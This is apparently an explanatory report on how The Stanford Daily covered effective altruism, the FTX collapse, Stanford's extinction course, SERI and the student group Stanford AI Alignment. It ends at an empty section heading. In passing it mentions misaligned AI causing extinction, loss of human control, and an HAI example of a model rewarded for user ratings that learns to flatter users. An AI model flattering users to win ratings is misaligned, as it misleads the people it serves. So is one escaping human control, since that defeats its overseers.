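# The Stanford Daily's reporting on AI safety, effective altruism and AI risk

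## The newspaper and the Stanford groups it covers

The Stanford Daily, or The Daily, is the student newspaper of Stanford University in California. According to its *About Us* page, it publishes from Sunday to Thursday during the academic year, with a circulation of 4,000. Its website carries news all year. In the 2020s it has covered effective altruism, campus groups that study human extinction, and the dispute over how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence. That dispute is also campus news because many of the AI industry's leaders studied at Stanford.

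### An independent student paper

Students founded the paper in 1892, a year after the university opened, as a pamphlet called The Daily Palo Alto. It belonged to the student government for eighty years, until the Vietnam War led to a separation. In October 1970 The Daily printed an op-ed, "Snitches and Oppression", in which the antiwar protester Diarmuid McGuire named two students who had testified against him and closed with the words "Take care of snitches." Stanford's president, Richard Lyman, called its publication "a journalistic atrocity", and the university feared lawsuits. By then both the paper and the university wanted to separate, according to The Stanford Daily's *'Freedom of the press'* (2023). Students approved the separation by 1,737 votes to 344, and in 1973 a new non-profit company, The Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation, took over the paper.

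The Daily's independence rests mostly on contracts. Bridges (2023), then chair of the company's board, described them in *What does Daily independence mean in practice?* The board had four current students, one recent graduate and four professionals from journalism, business, academia and law. The Daily leases its building from the university, and a memorandum between the two sets the limits of university control. Professors and administrators have no say in what the paper prints, and the company has lawyers to enforce this. An institute that dislikes an article about its AI research can therefore complain but cannot stop the paper from publishing it.

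The Daily's finances are a little less separate. Its money comes from advertising and circulation, plus a yearly printing subsidy from the student government, which has been separate from the university since 1995. The Stanford Review, a rival conservative student publication, objected to an earlier student government payment. Its article *Daily Gets Student Fees Despite Donation* reported that The Daily received nearly $50,000 in student fees in 2008 from a student senate that wrongly believed the paper was in deficit.

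The Daily's 2022–23 investigation of Stanford's president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, best shows what the paper can do. It reported allegations of manipulated images in research he had co-authored, and he announced his resignation after an independent review. The paper has also missed large stories on its own campus. In 2015, an anonymous newsletter, the Fountain Hopper, was the first to publish the sexual assault allegations against the student Brock Turner.

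The staff turns over quickly. The Daily divides its work into "volumes" of about six months each, and recent editors-in-chief have served two. The Stanford Daily's *Letter from the Editors* (2026), which closed Volume 268, records that Greta Reich led Volumes 267 and 268 and left exactly a year after starting. George Porteous took over on February 1, 2026 and stayed on for Volume 270. The reporters and editors are volunteers, and 74 new ones joined in the autumn of 2025. An article from May 2020 and one from autumn 2026 are about thirteen volumes apart, so hardly anyone can have worked on both. If the coverage leans the same way across those years, the cause has to be something that outlasts the staff, such as the written rules, the kind of student who joins, or the campus sources who keep giving interviews.

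### News reports, outside opinion and editorials

Three kinds of article appear under The Daily's name, and they carry different authority.

The Stanford Daily's own reporters write its news reports, and the paper stands behind them as an institution. Its *Our Policies and Standards* concedes that "completely objective reporting is impossible" but asks reporters to work without a preconceived agenda. Nobody may write about the same topic for both the News and Opinions sections without the editor-in-chief's approval. Under the conflict-of-interest rules, an active member of the club Stanford in Government, for example, could not cover that club's internal politics. By the same reasoning, an active member of a student AI safety group should not report on that group. But the editors present all these rules as guidance and allow for exceptions.

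The Stanford Daily publishes opinion pieces by contributors outside its staff under the label "From the Community." These contributors might be professors, alumni, or students. The paper's *Opinion Section policies* set a limit of 1,600 words, require at least two rounds of revision, and state that "All factual claims must be substantiated." An editor must find the argument good enough to print, but the paper does not necessarily agree with it. The section also runs columns by its own student writers, who likewise speak for themselves.

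Editorials are the easiest pieces to misread because they are unsigned and sound official. They come from the Editorial Board, a small group of opinions editors, columnists and at least one member of the wider Stanford community. Under the Volume 267 rules in The Stanford Daily's *About the Editorial Board*, five of seven voting members had to approve an editorial, and the editor-in-chief could veto it but not vote. The current board "does not represent the views of the newsroom" or those of the paper as a whole, according to The Stanford Daily's *Vol. 270 Editorial Board* page.

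Under an earlier arrangement, the editor-in-chief chaired the editorial board of Volume 248, which by the volume count served around autumn 2015. The Stanford Daily's *Vol. 248 Editorial Board* page stated that editorials "represent the views of The Stanford Daily". Readers who go by that old rule will misjudge recent editorials. Many also seem to take any opinion piece as the paper's own view. The Stanford Daily's *Public Editor* column, in which a staff member reviews the paper's conduct, noted this during the COVID-19 pandemic and asked for clearer published guidelines.

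### The ban on AI-generated work

In July 2026 the editors published a letter defending a rule that everything in The Daily must be the work of humans. The Stanford Daily's *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* bars writers from using AI to draft an article, op-ed or personal essay. Submitting AI-generated text without disclosing it counts as plagiarism. Editors may not use AI either, even to copy edit with a tool such as Grammarly. The ban also covers photographs, video, graphics, cartoons and crossword clues, and the executive editors delete reader comments that are plainly machine-written. But reporters may use AI to search, extract data from documents and write code for data analysis, if they verify the results and keep confidential material out of the tools. Every staff member must sign the policy.

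The Stanford Daily's *Letter from the Editors* (2026) gives several reasons for the ban. Students join the paper to learn to report and write, and they do not learn this if a machine does the hard part. Many of the editors also believe that the technology "subtly encourages dishonesty among staffers". Readers trust that the person named in the byline wrote the sentences. The editors add that good campus journalism comes from being at the scene, or from lived experience in the case of essays, and that articles based only on internet sources rarely surprise anyone. They expect later staff to revisit the rule as the models improve.

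The editors' reasons for the rule are not a position on AI risk, since each would hold even if AI could never hurt anyone outside the newsroom. The editors wrote nothing about extinction, regulation or a slowdown. The rule also doesn't separate people by their view of the danger, since someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may use it every day, and someone who thinks talk of extinction is marketing may refuse to use it. The editors did cite "overwhelming feedback" from the newsroom, which is decent evidence that student journalists in 2026 disliked machine-written prose, but it doesn't show how the same students would report a lecture on human extinction.

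### Effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and try to act on what they find. They compare causes as well as charities, asking, for instance, whether a career spent on preventing pandemics would help more people than one spent on reducing poverty.

Such comparisons have led many of them to focus on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The Stanford Daily's news report *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) similarly described threats that could "destroy human civilization or drive the entire species extinct". Global catastrophic risk is a broader term that also includes worldwide disasters from which humanity might recover.

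AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems, including catastrophic harm. The term is broad enough to cause confusion, because people who test chatbots and people who worry about human extinction can both say they work on AI safety. Stanford HAI's *What is AI Safety?*, a glossary entry from the university's main AI institute, covers accidents, misuse such as fraud and cyberattacks, and "loss of human control". The institute also classifies a study of therapy chatbots that gave dangerous responses as AI safety.

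AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Stanford HAI's *What is AI Alignment?* gives the example of a system that optimises "a metric that misses the real objective". A model rewarded for high user ratings, for instance, may learn to flatter users. Some campus organisers have used the term more broadly. In *The Tree of Life*, a founding plan for a Stanford student group, Mukobi (2022) used "AI alignment" for any work that directly reduces existential risk from AI, including policy and strategy. This usage was meant to distinguish the group from a Stanford faculty centre that already had "AI safety" in its name.

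### Six groups at Stanford

Stanford Effective Altruism is a student group that runs reading groups and career programmes. Its seven-week introductory course covers moral philosophy, how to choose between causes, and career planning. AI is one of several causes the group covers, although Mukobi reported that some members in 2022 felt it had become only about AI.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which began in 2020, brings faculty and students together to work on threats to civilisation as a whole. The *Existential Risks* page of the Luby Lab, a Stanford laboratory that works with SERI, lists nuclear war, pandemics, bioterrorism and extreme climate change among these threats. AI also features prominently in SERI's work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was the first speaker on the programme of its April 2026 symposium.

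Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) is the student group that Mukobi was planning. It split off from Stanford Effective Altruism in 2022 so that students could take up AI risk without also taking up EA. Its mission is to move students into AI safety careers, build a campus community and do research, with a focus on catastrophic risk.

The Stanford Center for AI Safety is a faculty-led engineering venture whose three co-directors come from computer science and from aeronautics and astronautics. Much of its work aims to prove mathematically that a system such as a self-driving vehicle or a drone will stay within safe limits. Co-director Clark Barrett has called existential risk "one of the aspects of AI safety we care about" in a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks (Future of Life Institute's *Clark Barrett*).

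Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) is the broadest of the six. Its *About* page dates its launch to 2019 and describes research, teaching and policy work that draws on all seven of the university's schools. James Landay, one of its leaders, told The Daily that "It can't just be technologists who decide" how AI reshapes society. The quote appears in *At five years old, Institute for Human-Centered AI looks to the future* by Shankaran, whom The Daily identified as a news writer covering HAI.

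Researchers and students launched Stanford Critical AI, the newest of these groups, in March 2026 with a grant from the university's McCoy Family Center for Ethics, to examine how AI reshapes "power, ethics, and governance". Its members study surveillance, bias against marginalised communities and the neglect of languages such as Quechua. People already suffer these harms, and the members mainly ask who controls the technology and who pays for it.

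The six groups have people in common. Local effective altruists helped form SERI, SAIA grew out of Stanford Effective Altruism, and Mukobi hoped to place SAIA under SERI or the Center for AI Safety so that it could benefit from their reputation. A co-founder of Stanford Critical AI holds a fellowship at HAI, and several of the group's faculty advisors are senior fellows there.

### Four questions for each article

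The Daily requires three sources with diverse perspectives for each article, according to *Professional Newsroom, Student Staff*, an account of a newsroom tour in the high school newspaper OHS Observer. Because the Stanford groups overlap, a reporter can quote three people without getting diverse perspectives. For example, an organiser from Stanford Effective Altruism, another from SAIA and a student from SERI may well share the same outlook.

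The Daily's standards require reporters to contact any person or organisation about whom a source makes an assertion. This protects people who are accused, but does little to bring other views into a dispute about ideas. A student who says that AI may end humanity has accused nobody in particular, so the rule doesn't require the reporter to call anyone. Some people are missing from the coverage for other reasons. In The Stanford Daily's *Letter from the Editors* (2026) for Student Press Freedom Day, the editors wrote that fear of losing a visa has deterred non-citizen students from commenting on political subjects.

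The standards call for reporters to verify all factual information from sources. A reporter can confirm a grant, an enrolment figure or a survey result with a document or a phone call. Nobody can verify a forecast of catastrophe that way, but a reporter can ask what it is based on and whether other experts agree with it.

Whether a piece is news or opinion determines how much weight the other questions carry. A news report that leaves out the main objection to a claim fails The Daily's own standards, but the writer of a From the Community piece may argue one side as long as the facts are accurate and the reasoning is sound. An editorial expresses the view of the board that approved it, and most of those members will have left the board within a year or two.

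## Effective altruism in the opinion pages and the FTX scandal

Between 2015 and 2017, student writers in The Daily's opinion pages argued over whether a Stanford graduate who wants to do good should take a well-paid job and give away much of the salary. Effective altruists call this earning to give. The philosopher Peter Singer, the movement's best-known advocate, had spoken at a public event and conference on campus seven weeks before the first column, according to *PACS scholars on effective altruism* (2015), a notice from Stanford PACS, one of the centres that hosted him.

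### Three columns on getting rich to do good

Chaudhary (2015), in *Get rich first*, argued against the advice in the title, criticising the "donor mentality" of planning to earn a fortune and then donate it. The column never mentions effective altruism. Chaudhary defined a just society as one in which people's wealth depends only on the effort they choose to make, and not on race, family or talent. Charity would have no place there, because a gift would give someone more than their effort had earned. In existing society, Chaudhary argued, charity helps the victims of unfair schools, healthcare and job markets without repairing those institutions. Donors also favour people near them or of their own faith, and calling them generous suggests that they came by their money fairly. Chaudhary therefore advised students who want social change to look for careers in reforming institutions.

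Much of this shows only that charity is not enough. Chaudhary argued that private charity "alone" cannot produce a just society. Few donors would dispute that, and they can fund a reform campaign as easily as food. Effective altruists also complain that donors favour their own, and they rank charities partly to correct for it. The objection about unfairly earned money is harder to answer because it holds however well the donor spends the money.

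In *Ethical snake oil*, published on December 2, Lesiv (2016) attacked effective altruism by name. She argued that Silicon Valley's products destroy jobs as well as create things people want. She also argued that effective altruism reduces ethics to cost-benefit analysis, so that anyone who donates enough can stop asking how their own work affects others. She asked whether a person is still acting ethically if the job that funds deworming for hundreds of children also puts thousands of journalists out of work. She credited the movement with saving many lives. She concluded that students should examine the effects of everything they do and put up with the discomfort.

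Her account of Singer is less careful. She quoted him as writing that effective altruists see little point in feeling guilty, but she gave no quotation for her claim that he insists compassion and sympathy are distracting impulses. "Don't discriminate by industry" is also her own wording.

Pether (2017), in *Why ‘earning to give’ is a great option for Stanford graduates*, made the opposite case on April 21, about nine weeks before graduating. His argument depends on replaceability. If an advocacy group hired him as a campaign manager, he would add only the difference between his work and that of the runner-up, who would have done a decent job too. If he instead became a software engineer and donated enough to pay a campaign manager's salary, the group could employ two people instead of one, and the engineer he displaced would probably have spent the whole salary on themselves. Pether allowed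 that someone far more capable than the other applicants should take the advocacy job, and that some people will find a direct way of doing good that beats donating. He also pointed readers to a critic of the movement, Emily Clough.

None of the three wrote about AI. Pether came closest by briefly mentioning "dangerous new technologies" that could harm billions of people, but the column's main example is malaria nets.

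### The case in Pether's own figures

Pether took $82,500 as the average salary of a Stanford graduate with a bachelor's degree and assumed a donation of 10 percent before tax, or $8,250 a year. He used an online tool from Giving What We Can, an organisation that recommends charities to its members, to calculate that this would buy 1,270 bednets and save two lives a year. That is about $6.50 per net and $4,125 per life saved.

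But if the advocacy job pays $50,000 (an assumed figure, since Pether gave none), an $8,250 donation covers only about a sixth of a campaign manager's salary. Pether would have to give away 61 percent of his pre-tax income to fund the post alone, or find five other donors like himself. Giving 10 percent therefore adds about a sixth of a worker, while taking the job adds only the margin by which Pether outperforms the runner-up. Donating is still better if he would do the job 10 percent better than the runner-up, but he should take the job if he would do it 30 percent better.

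He also assumed that the runner-up's work is lost if she misses out. She might well find a similar post elsewhere, in which case hiring him adds most of a worker to the field, not just the difference between the two candidates. The calculation favours donating when good causes are short of money, and direct work when they are short of capable people. One strong reply for Pether is that a donor can send money to whichever cause does the most good, while an employee is tied to one organisation. The donor could even fund a group that reforms institutions, which is where Chaudhary wanted graduates to work.

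Replaceability also bears on Lesiv's objection, although neither columnist applied it there. If Pether turned down the engineering job, someone else would take it and the journalists would still lose theirs. On that reasoning, he adds little harm by accepting, and his donation is a clear gain. To answer this, Lesiv would have to assume that people are responsible for harm they take part in even when it would have happened without them. Many people believe that, but she didn't argue for it. Her objection is strongest where the harm depends on one particular person, as when a company's founder defrauds its customers.

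### The Stanford Review's reply

The Stanford Review, a rival student publication, responded to one of these columns in *Effective Self-Justification*. Its writer cited only "a recent article in the Stanford Daily", almost certainly Pether's. The reply summarises the replaceability argument and contrasts nonprofit staff with a software engineer who donates her salary, both ideas from his column. It also mentions State Department officials leaving under the Trump administration, so it appeared in 2017 or later. Chaudhary and Lesiv had both written before then and had argued against earning to give.

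The Review's writer asked what would happen if Stanford graduates widely adopted the argument, rather than whether its logic was sound. The writer argued that large donations buy influence over schools and other public institutions, and that voters cannot remove a donor whose ideas fail. The example was Bill Gates, whom Stanford professor Rob Reich had called an "unelected superintendent" of several school districts. A sincere effective altruist might also lose sight of the original goal after decades in finance and then use that influence selfishly. The writer urged graduates to go into politics instead, like Michael Tubbs, who became mayor of Stockton. This position, published in a conservative outlet, was close to that of Chaudhary, who had also wanted graduates to work on public institutions.

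A person giving $8,250 a year gains no such power, so the objection applies only to the very rich. The Stanford Review also accused effective altruists of dismissing politicians as replaceable, but Pether had not mentioned politicians. Still, the warning about a donor corrupted by wealth and influence looked better five years later. (The Review came back to the subject of effective altruists in October 2026.)

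### FTX as a law school story

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave to effective altruist causes. Hoffower (2022), writing in Fortune, called him "a strong proponent of 'earning to give'". FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, with at least $8 billion of customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. How far he believed in the movement is unclear. After the collapse he told Vox that his talk of ethics had been part of a "dumb game", according to The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*

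FTX's collapse was a local story for The Daily because Sam Bankman-Fried's parents, Joseph Bankman and Barbara Fried, were professors at Stanford Law School and had raised him on campus. The earliest Daily piece on the collapse that searches found is *93% of FTX crypto value, Berkeley FTX Stadium disappear* (Ochuba, 2022), a satirical article from November 15 about most of the seats and turf vanishing from a football stadium named after the exchange.

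The first news report found, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s parents will not be teaching at Stanford Law School* (Riley, 2022), appeared on December 7. It said that Bankman had cancelled his one winter class and that Fried was not listed for any courses. Fried told The Daily that her decision to retire was "long-planned" and had "nothing to do with anything else going on". Her absence from the course listings does not show when she made that decision. Riley added that, as an emerita professor, Fried had no regular teaching duties. Bankman did not respond to Riley.

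Mathews and Sraders (2022), in *Stanford law professors are entangled in Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX mess*, reported Bankman's withdrawal from teaching in Fortune a day before The Daily did, and credited The San Francisco Standard. The Daily added Fried's statement. KTVU's *Parents of FTX's Sam Bankman-Fried not teaching at Stanford next quarter* nevertheless credited The Daily with breaking the news. Bankman has since returned to teaching, and Stanford University's *Joseph Bankman* profile lists courses for 2024–25 and 2025–26.

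The Daily's reporting on the campus reaction was thin. When a court released Bankman-Fried to his parents' home, Riley wrote in *Sam Bankman-Fried to be under house arrest on Stanford campus* (2022) that "some students" were unhappy about how it reflected on Stanford. Riley quoted one, Alexander Worley, who called it "a pathetic look". Worley put the alleged fraud at $1.8 billion, while the same article says more than $8 billion was missing, and Riley did not explain the difference. The article came out on December 23, when most students were away. Mathews and Sraders, who had spent a day on campus earlier that month, reported more of the reaction. A third-year law student told them that many students had not heard of FTX, and that those who had mostly saw it as a case study that happened to be linked to the law school.

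In January 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s parents receive threats while on Stanford campus* (Chor, 2023) covered the threats and the extra security around the house. *FTX could owe Stanford money, creditors list shows* (Riley, 2023) reported that the university was on a list of possible creditors, but noted that being listed did not prove a debt.

The most ambitious piece was *S.B.F. is leaving campus* (August 2023), by Theo Baker, The Stanford Daily's investigations editor. Baker used internal emails to show that Bankman was still working for the law school and was due to interview a job candidate weeks before his son's trial. He also described court filings about a $10 million payment from Bankman-Fried to his father. He discovered that Bankman-Fried had been due to speak to a Stanford class on technology ethics, but did not say who had invited him or what the talk was about. The article also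 covers other frauds with Stanford connections and the damage to the university's reputation.

After the conviction, The Stanford Daily's *Professors analyze implications of guilty verdict in FTX trial* (2023) quoted two Stanford law professors, a finance professor and a securities lawyer on the defendant's credibility, the regulation of cryptocurrency and the loss of trust in financial institutions. It quoted no philosophers or scholars of philanthropy. When the judge imposed a 25-year sentence in March 2024, The Stanford Daily compared it with the 11 years given to Elizabeth Holmes, the Stanford dropout who founded Theranos.

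### What the reporters left out

None of these eight news reports mentions effective altruism. The clearest missed opportunity is the report on Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm and pleaded guilty to fraud. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford alum Caroline Ellison ’16 apologizes for wrongdoing that led to FTX* (2022) gave her degree and graduation year but did not mention that she had joined an effective altruism club at Stanford, which The Boston Globe (2022) had reported three weeks earlier. The Daily was better placed than any other newspaper to find people who remembered her there, and the club's current members could have said whether the scandal had changed their minds about earning to give.

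Even a reporter covering only the law school had reason to ask about effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had recommended $10,000 for an effective altruism group for Stanford law students, to pay for a speaker series and other activities. Longterm Wiki's *Associated Students of Stanford University* dates the grant to August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed. Bankman had promoted the idea that his son was using crypto to save the world through charity, according to New York Times extracts in TaxProf Blog's *The Stanford Law Prof Parents In The Middle Of FTX’s Collapse*.

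Stanford had also received FTX money. A lawsuit alleged that Bankman had steered $5.5 million to the university, including about $4 million for pandemic preparedness (Fortune, 2023). The parents' lawyers denied the claims. Stanford promised to return the gifts in full (Pollard and Randles, 2023). Searches found no Daily report on the gifts.

Searches also found no Daily article about Stanford Effective Altruism from after November 2022, though a less prominent one may exist. The group was still recruiting in 2026, according to its website. Among student papers elsewhere, The Harvard Crimson examined the movement at Harvard, and The Yale Herald (2024) ran a piece by a student who had sat in on an introductory fellowship at Yale during the term FTX failed. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar published a forceful critique, but in Wired rather than the Daily. Wenar (2024) wrote that the movement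 was "heavily recruiting young people" at universities like Stanford and called Bankman-Fried its "perfect prophet".

The omission spared the movement some awkward questions, but that is weak evidence that the newsroom wanted to protect it. Baker harshly criticized the law school and the university, which both had more power over student journalists than a reading group did. More likely, reporters followed the court filings and the two professors, who were the obvious Stanford connection. Turnover may also have played a part, since more than five years had passed since Pether's column and few people in the newsroom in 2022 are likely to have known that The Daily had once debated earning to give.

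## The extinction course and the student AI safety groups

The Daily interviewed the president of Stanford Effective Altruism for a report on the launch of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) in May 2020, two and a half years before FTX collapsed. Twelve days after that report, the paper published another on the course that SERI grew out of.

### Two reports from spring 2020

In 2017 Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist at Stanford's medical school, emailed Paul Edwards, an expert on nuclear war and climate change whom he had never met, to ask for help teaching a class on preventing human extinction. Edwards agreed within half an hour. They first taught the course, THINK 65, "Preventing Human Extinction", in spring 2019. It had about 100 students in its second year, according to Cooper Veit's report on SERI for The Stanford Daily.

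Smiti Mittal reported in The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020) that the class covered four threats: climate change and environmental degradation, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, and misaligned AI. Each student researched one threat. Henry Bradley worked on a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and Zixian Ma worked on a misaligned AI system that causes extinction.

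Both professors said COVID-19 did not belong on the list. Luby told Veit that the worst disasters short of extinction would leave humanity "largely illiterate", with no hope of recovery. Edwards used the pandemic to teach about climate change. He told Mittal that changes in individual behaviour were cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by only 5 to 8 percent, and concluded that larger cuts would need new infrastructure.

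SERI opened on May 15, 2020, as a joint project of three Stanford programmes and the local effective altruists. It offered undergraduates $7,500 each for a ten-week remote summer research project, and Veit reported that Open Philanthropy would pay for 10 to 20 of them. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the president of Stanford Effective Altruism, helped to design the programme and described preventing extinction as a natural extension of the movement's thinking. Applicants proposed projects on nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most often, climate change. AI was on the syllabus in 2020, but most of these students seem to have wanted to work on other subjects.

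### Six people from the same circle

Veit and Mittal quoted six people between them, all from the course or SERI: the two professors, Jeyapragasan and three students. The closest thing to a complaint came from a student who found it "a bit depressing" to dwell on the problems without thinking about solutions.

Student papers often cover a new course or programme this way, and readers don't expect a hostile expert in an article about a summer stipend. But neither report explained how AI might wipe out humanity, though both repeated the disputed claim that it could. Veit's only explanation was the phrase "uncontrollable artificial intelligence". By calling a computer science professor, the reporters could have told readers whether people who built such systems took the danger seriously.

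Veit's cost estimate also needed checking. Veit wrote, without giving a source, that accepting every proposal would have cost "millions of dollars", but mentioned only "scores" of detailed applications. With a stipend of $7,500 each, a hundred projects would cost $750,000, and it would take 267 to pass $2 million. There may have been far more applications than "scores" suggests, or other costs besides the stipends.

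The Daily reported even less about the money. Veit named Open Philanthropy without explaining what it was or how much it had given, and Mittal did not mention it. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University* grant page lists a $250,000 grant to Luby and Edwards for student education about global catastrophic risks, awarded in December 2019, five months before the launch. The stipends Veit described would have used at most 60 percent of the grant.

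### What The Daily corrected

The Stanford Daily changed Veit's report at least twice. An undated note corrects two errors: the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, is not based at MIT, and SERI's plans to host the philosopher Toby Ord were not yet definite.

A second note, from the afternoon of May 22, less than two days after publication, lists three changes concerning Jeyapragasan. The revised article makes clear that he designed SERI with other people, better describes how he saw the outlook of SERI's members, and reflects that he "did not link Luby and Edwards to Open Philanthropy funding."

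The paper did not print the old wording, but the earlier version presumably credited him with bringing the professors and the funder together. The article still includes Luby's vague recollection that "someone at Effective Altruism, maybe Kuhan, reached out to us". Open Philanthropy also contacted Luby, but the article still does not explain how the funder heard about the course. The Daily called this change an update, although it withdrew a factual claim about who had arranged the money. All three changes concern one man, so he probably asked for them.

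The corrections were incomplete. The article still gives the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which is not a university group, as an example of "similar groups at other universities", and the second note misspells Jeyapragasan's name. These look like the mistakes of a hurried student newsroom, and they don't favour either side of any argument about extinction.

### How SAIA grew out of Stanford Effective Altruism

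Open Philanthropy's support grew quickly after the launch. In January 2021 it recommended $1.5 million over two years for student fellowships, research, career development, speakers and faculty support, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given SERI $125,000 and Effective Altruism Funds had given it $60,000, according to the entry *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site.

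More of the work was now about AI. SERI collaborated with a Berkeley non-profit on MATS, a training programme in AI alignment research. Three grants totalling $1,008,127 supported the programme's second cohort, according to Longterm Wiki.

Stanford Effective Altruism's organisers noticed that AI speakers at their Monday dinners attracted students they had never met, including some who had decided not to apply to the group's introductory fellowship. So they split off SAIA as a separate group in spring 2022. The two groups were not fully separate at first, since Mukobi's EA Forum profile lists him as co-president of both.

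Mukobi drew his founding plan as a tree. The soil was a wide pool of students. Organisers would reach them through campus email lists and short talks at the start of classes, then invite them to an introductory session with free food and books. Those who signed up would join a reading group, the roots, where they could find out whether the work suited them. The most promising would become core members, the trunk, and have regular mentoring and weekly co-working sessions until they found a job in the field. Graduates, the branches, would return to advise newer students. Mukobi estimated that four organisers, each working ten hours a week, could support 64 reading-group members and 20 core members.

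He proposed to judge the group mainly by how many students took up AI alignment work because of it. He also considered the risk that people SAIA trained would make AI more powerful instead of safer. He argued that even equal numbers of each would be a good result, because far fewer people work on safety and one more makes a bigger difference there. That is plausible, but it depends on his assumption that most research on making AI more capable does little to speed up AI progress. A very talented graduate who joined a leading company might be an exception.

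A student had published a detailed plan to steer classmates into a particular career and expected outside donors to pay for it. This was a good campus story, but The Daily seems to have missed it. Searches for "Stanford AI Alignment", "SAIA" and "Mukobi" found no Daily article about the group, though they might not have turned up one that named only a later leader. The closest result about a student club was a Daily interview with leaders of Stanford ACM, a computing society, one of whom thought work on alignment "would be really cool".

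The Daily has covered AI risk. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, reported one prominent warning. Student AI safety groups are also newsworthy enough for a student paper. Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms* described a Yale group's eight-week fellowship on safety and catastrophic risk, and also covered another AI club.

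### The Washington Post's version

Nitasha Tiku wrote about SAIA in The Washington Post in July 2023, before the group's second academic year began. She interviewed Edwards and Mukobi at length and put questions to Open Philanthropy. The Anchorage Daily News reprinted the article.

Edwards, whom The Daily had already used as a source, told Tiku that he had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found some of them more concerned that AI would destroy mankind. Asked whether AI could take over enough computers to end humanity, he answered "Not happening", because too many humans were in the loop and would be for 20 or 30 years. He also complained that the movement's writers reviewed each other's work on online forums and bypassed academic experts. Luby found the arguments about AI more persuasive and had rearranged his lessons to emphasize the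 imminent risks.

The two people who taught the extinction course disagreed about AI, one of its four threats. Both spoke to The Daily in 2020, but neither report included their views on AI. Edwards's views may have changed after that, but The Daily could easily have asked each professor at the time which threat worried him most.

Tiku also interviewed a critic from outside the AI safety community, Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru told her, "The conversation is just hijacked". Gebru and other critics wanted attention for harms that already exist, such as racist algorithms that help decide who gets a mortgage, and AI models that companies train on artists' work without paying the artists. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that these harms deserve a strong response but, like the larger danger, come from AI systems that do not behave as their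 programmers intended.

Levine's reply fits the mortgage example fairly well, since a lender may not have meant its software to discriminate. It doesn't fit the artists' example, because a company that takes their work without payment has usually built the system it wanted, and better control over AI would not help the artists. Neither side gave Tiku evidence on whether concern about extinction draws money or attention away from present harms.

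Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had awarded Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million "to launch" SERI. The total is right, but according to the two grant records, only $250,000 came before the launch, and the other $1.5 million came eight months after it. She also reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a "pipeline of talent" to fight rogue AI, and that its fellowship paid student leaders as much as $80,000 a year.

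Aaron Gertler, who worked for Open Philanthropy, responded in the comments on the EA Forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023). He accepted the half-billion figure as roughly Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI over eight years, but said that less than 5 percent of it, or under $25 million, had gone to student groups, courses and similar activities. He said the $80,000 was for someone organising full-time in an expensive city, and that most grants to organisers were much lower. He described one group's budget of about $7,500 for food, books, software and an annual retreat as typical.

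Mukobi told Tiku that he understood why some people found the movement cultish. He had been sceptical himself when he first heard that AI could eradicate humanity, and had cared more about animal welfare, until rapid advances in AI made the warnings look prescient. By mid-2023, 100 students had completed SAIA's discussion courses. The group stopped giving away copies of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* after a racist email he had written decades earlier came to light.

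Tiku's article was also slanted. She called the students' fear "purely hypothetical" and wrote of donors recruiting "an army". She quoted Mukobi's plan to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" but left out the rest of the sentence, which limited this to the period before the group had "a more solid reputation". Readers on the forum disagreed about how much such choices mattered. One judged the article "within tolerance", while Jeff Kaufman pointed out in a comment on Lizka's post that the autonomous weapons Edwards feared were hypothetical as well. Even so, Tiku made clear that the danger was in dispute and who was paying for the work, while The Daily reported little about either beyond the funder's name.

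Much of what Tiku reported did not exist when Veit and Mittal were writing. SAIA was founded about two years later, and ChatGPT was released about two and a half years later. SERI was five days old when Veit's article came out and had not yet received its largest grant. By the time Tiku wrote, FTX's collapse had also made effective altruists' money a national story. The Daily's reporters could still have asked what Open Philanthropy was, how much it had given and why it wanted students to study extinction. The people they were already interviewing would have known at least some of the answers.

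### The course, SERI and SAIA in 2026

Edwards and Luby still teach "Preventing Human Extinction", now as COLLEGE 107, a four-unit spring course on how humanity might go extinct, or nearly so, within a hundred years. The reading includes apocalyptic fiction. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* page also lists introductions to AI safety and AI governance, both taught by Max Lamparth, so students can now study AI risk for Stanford credit without joining a club.

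The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) has come to look more like an academic centre. The website menu shown in its *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* lists undergraduate summer fellowships only for 2020 and 2021, but a conference or symposium for every year from 2023 to 2026. Open Philanthropy later added $630,000 for general support, according to its *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative general support*. In-person registration for the April 2026 symposium filled up. AI had a large place on the programme, which also included two sessions on defence against biological threats and others on weapons of mass destruction and on energy and the environment.

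Less public information is available about SAIA. In June 2023 Mukobi added a note to his founding post, in which he called the first year "quite successful" but warned that the group had diverged significantly from parts of the plan. He has since left Stanford, and his website describes research on governing and regulating advanced AI. The group's mission statement is still on its EA Forum page, but it does not show how many students take part now.

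## AI risk and AI policy in the paper, 2025 and 2026

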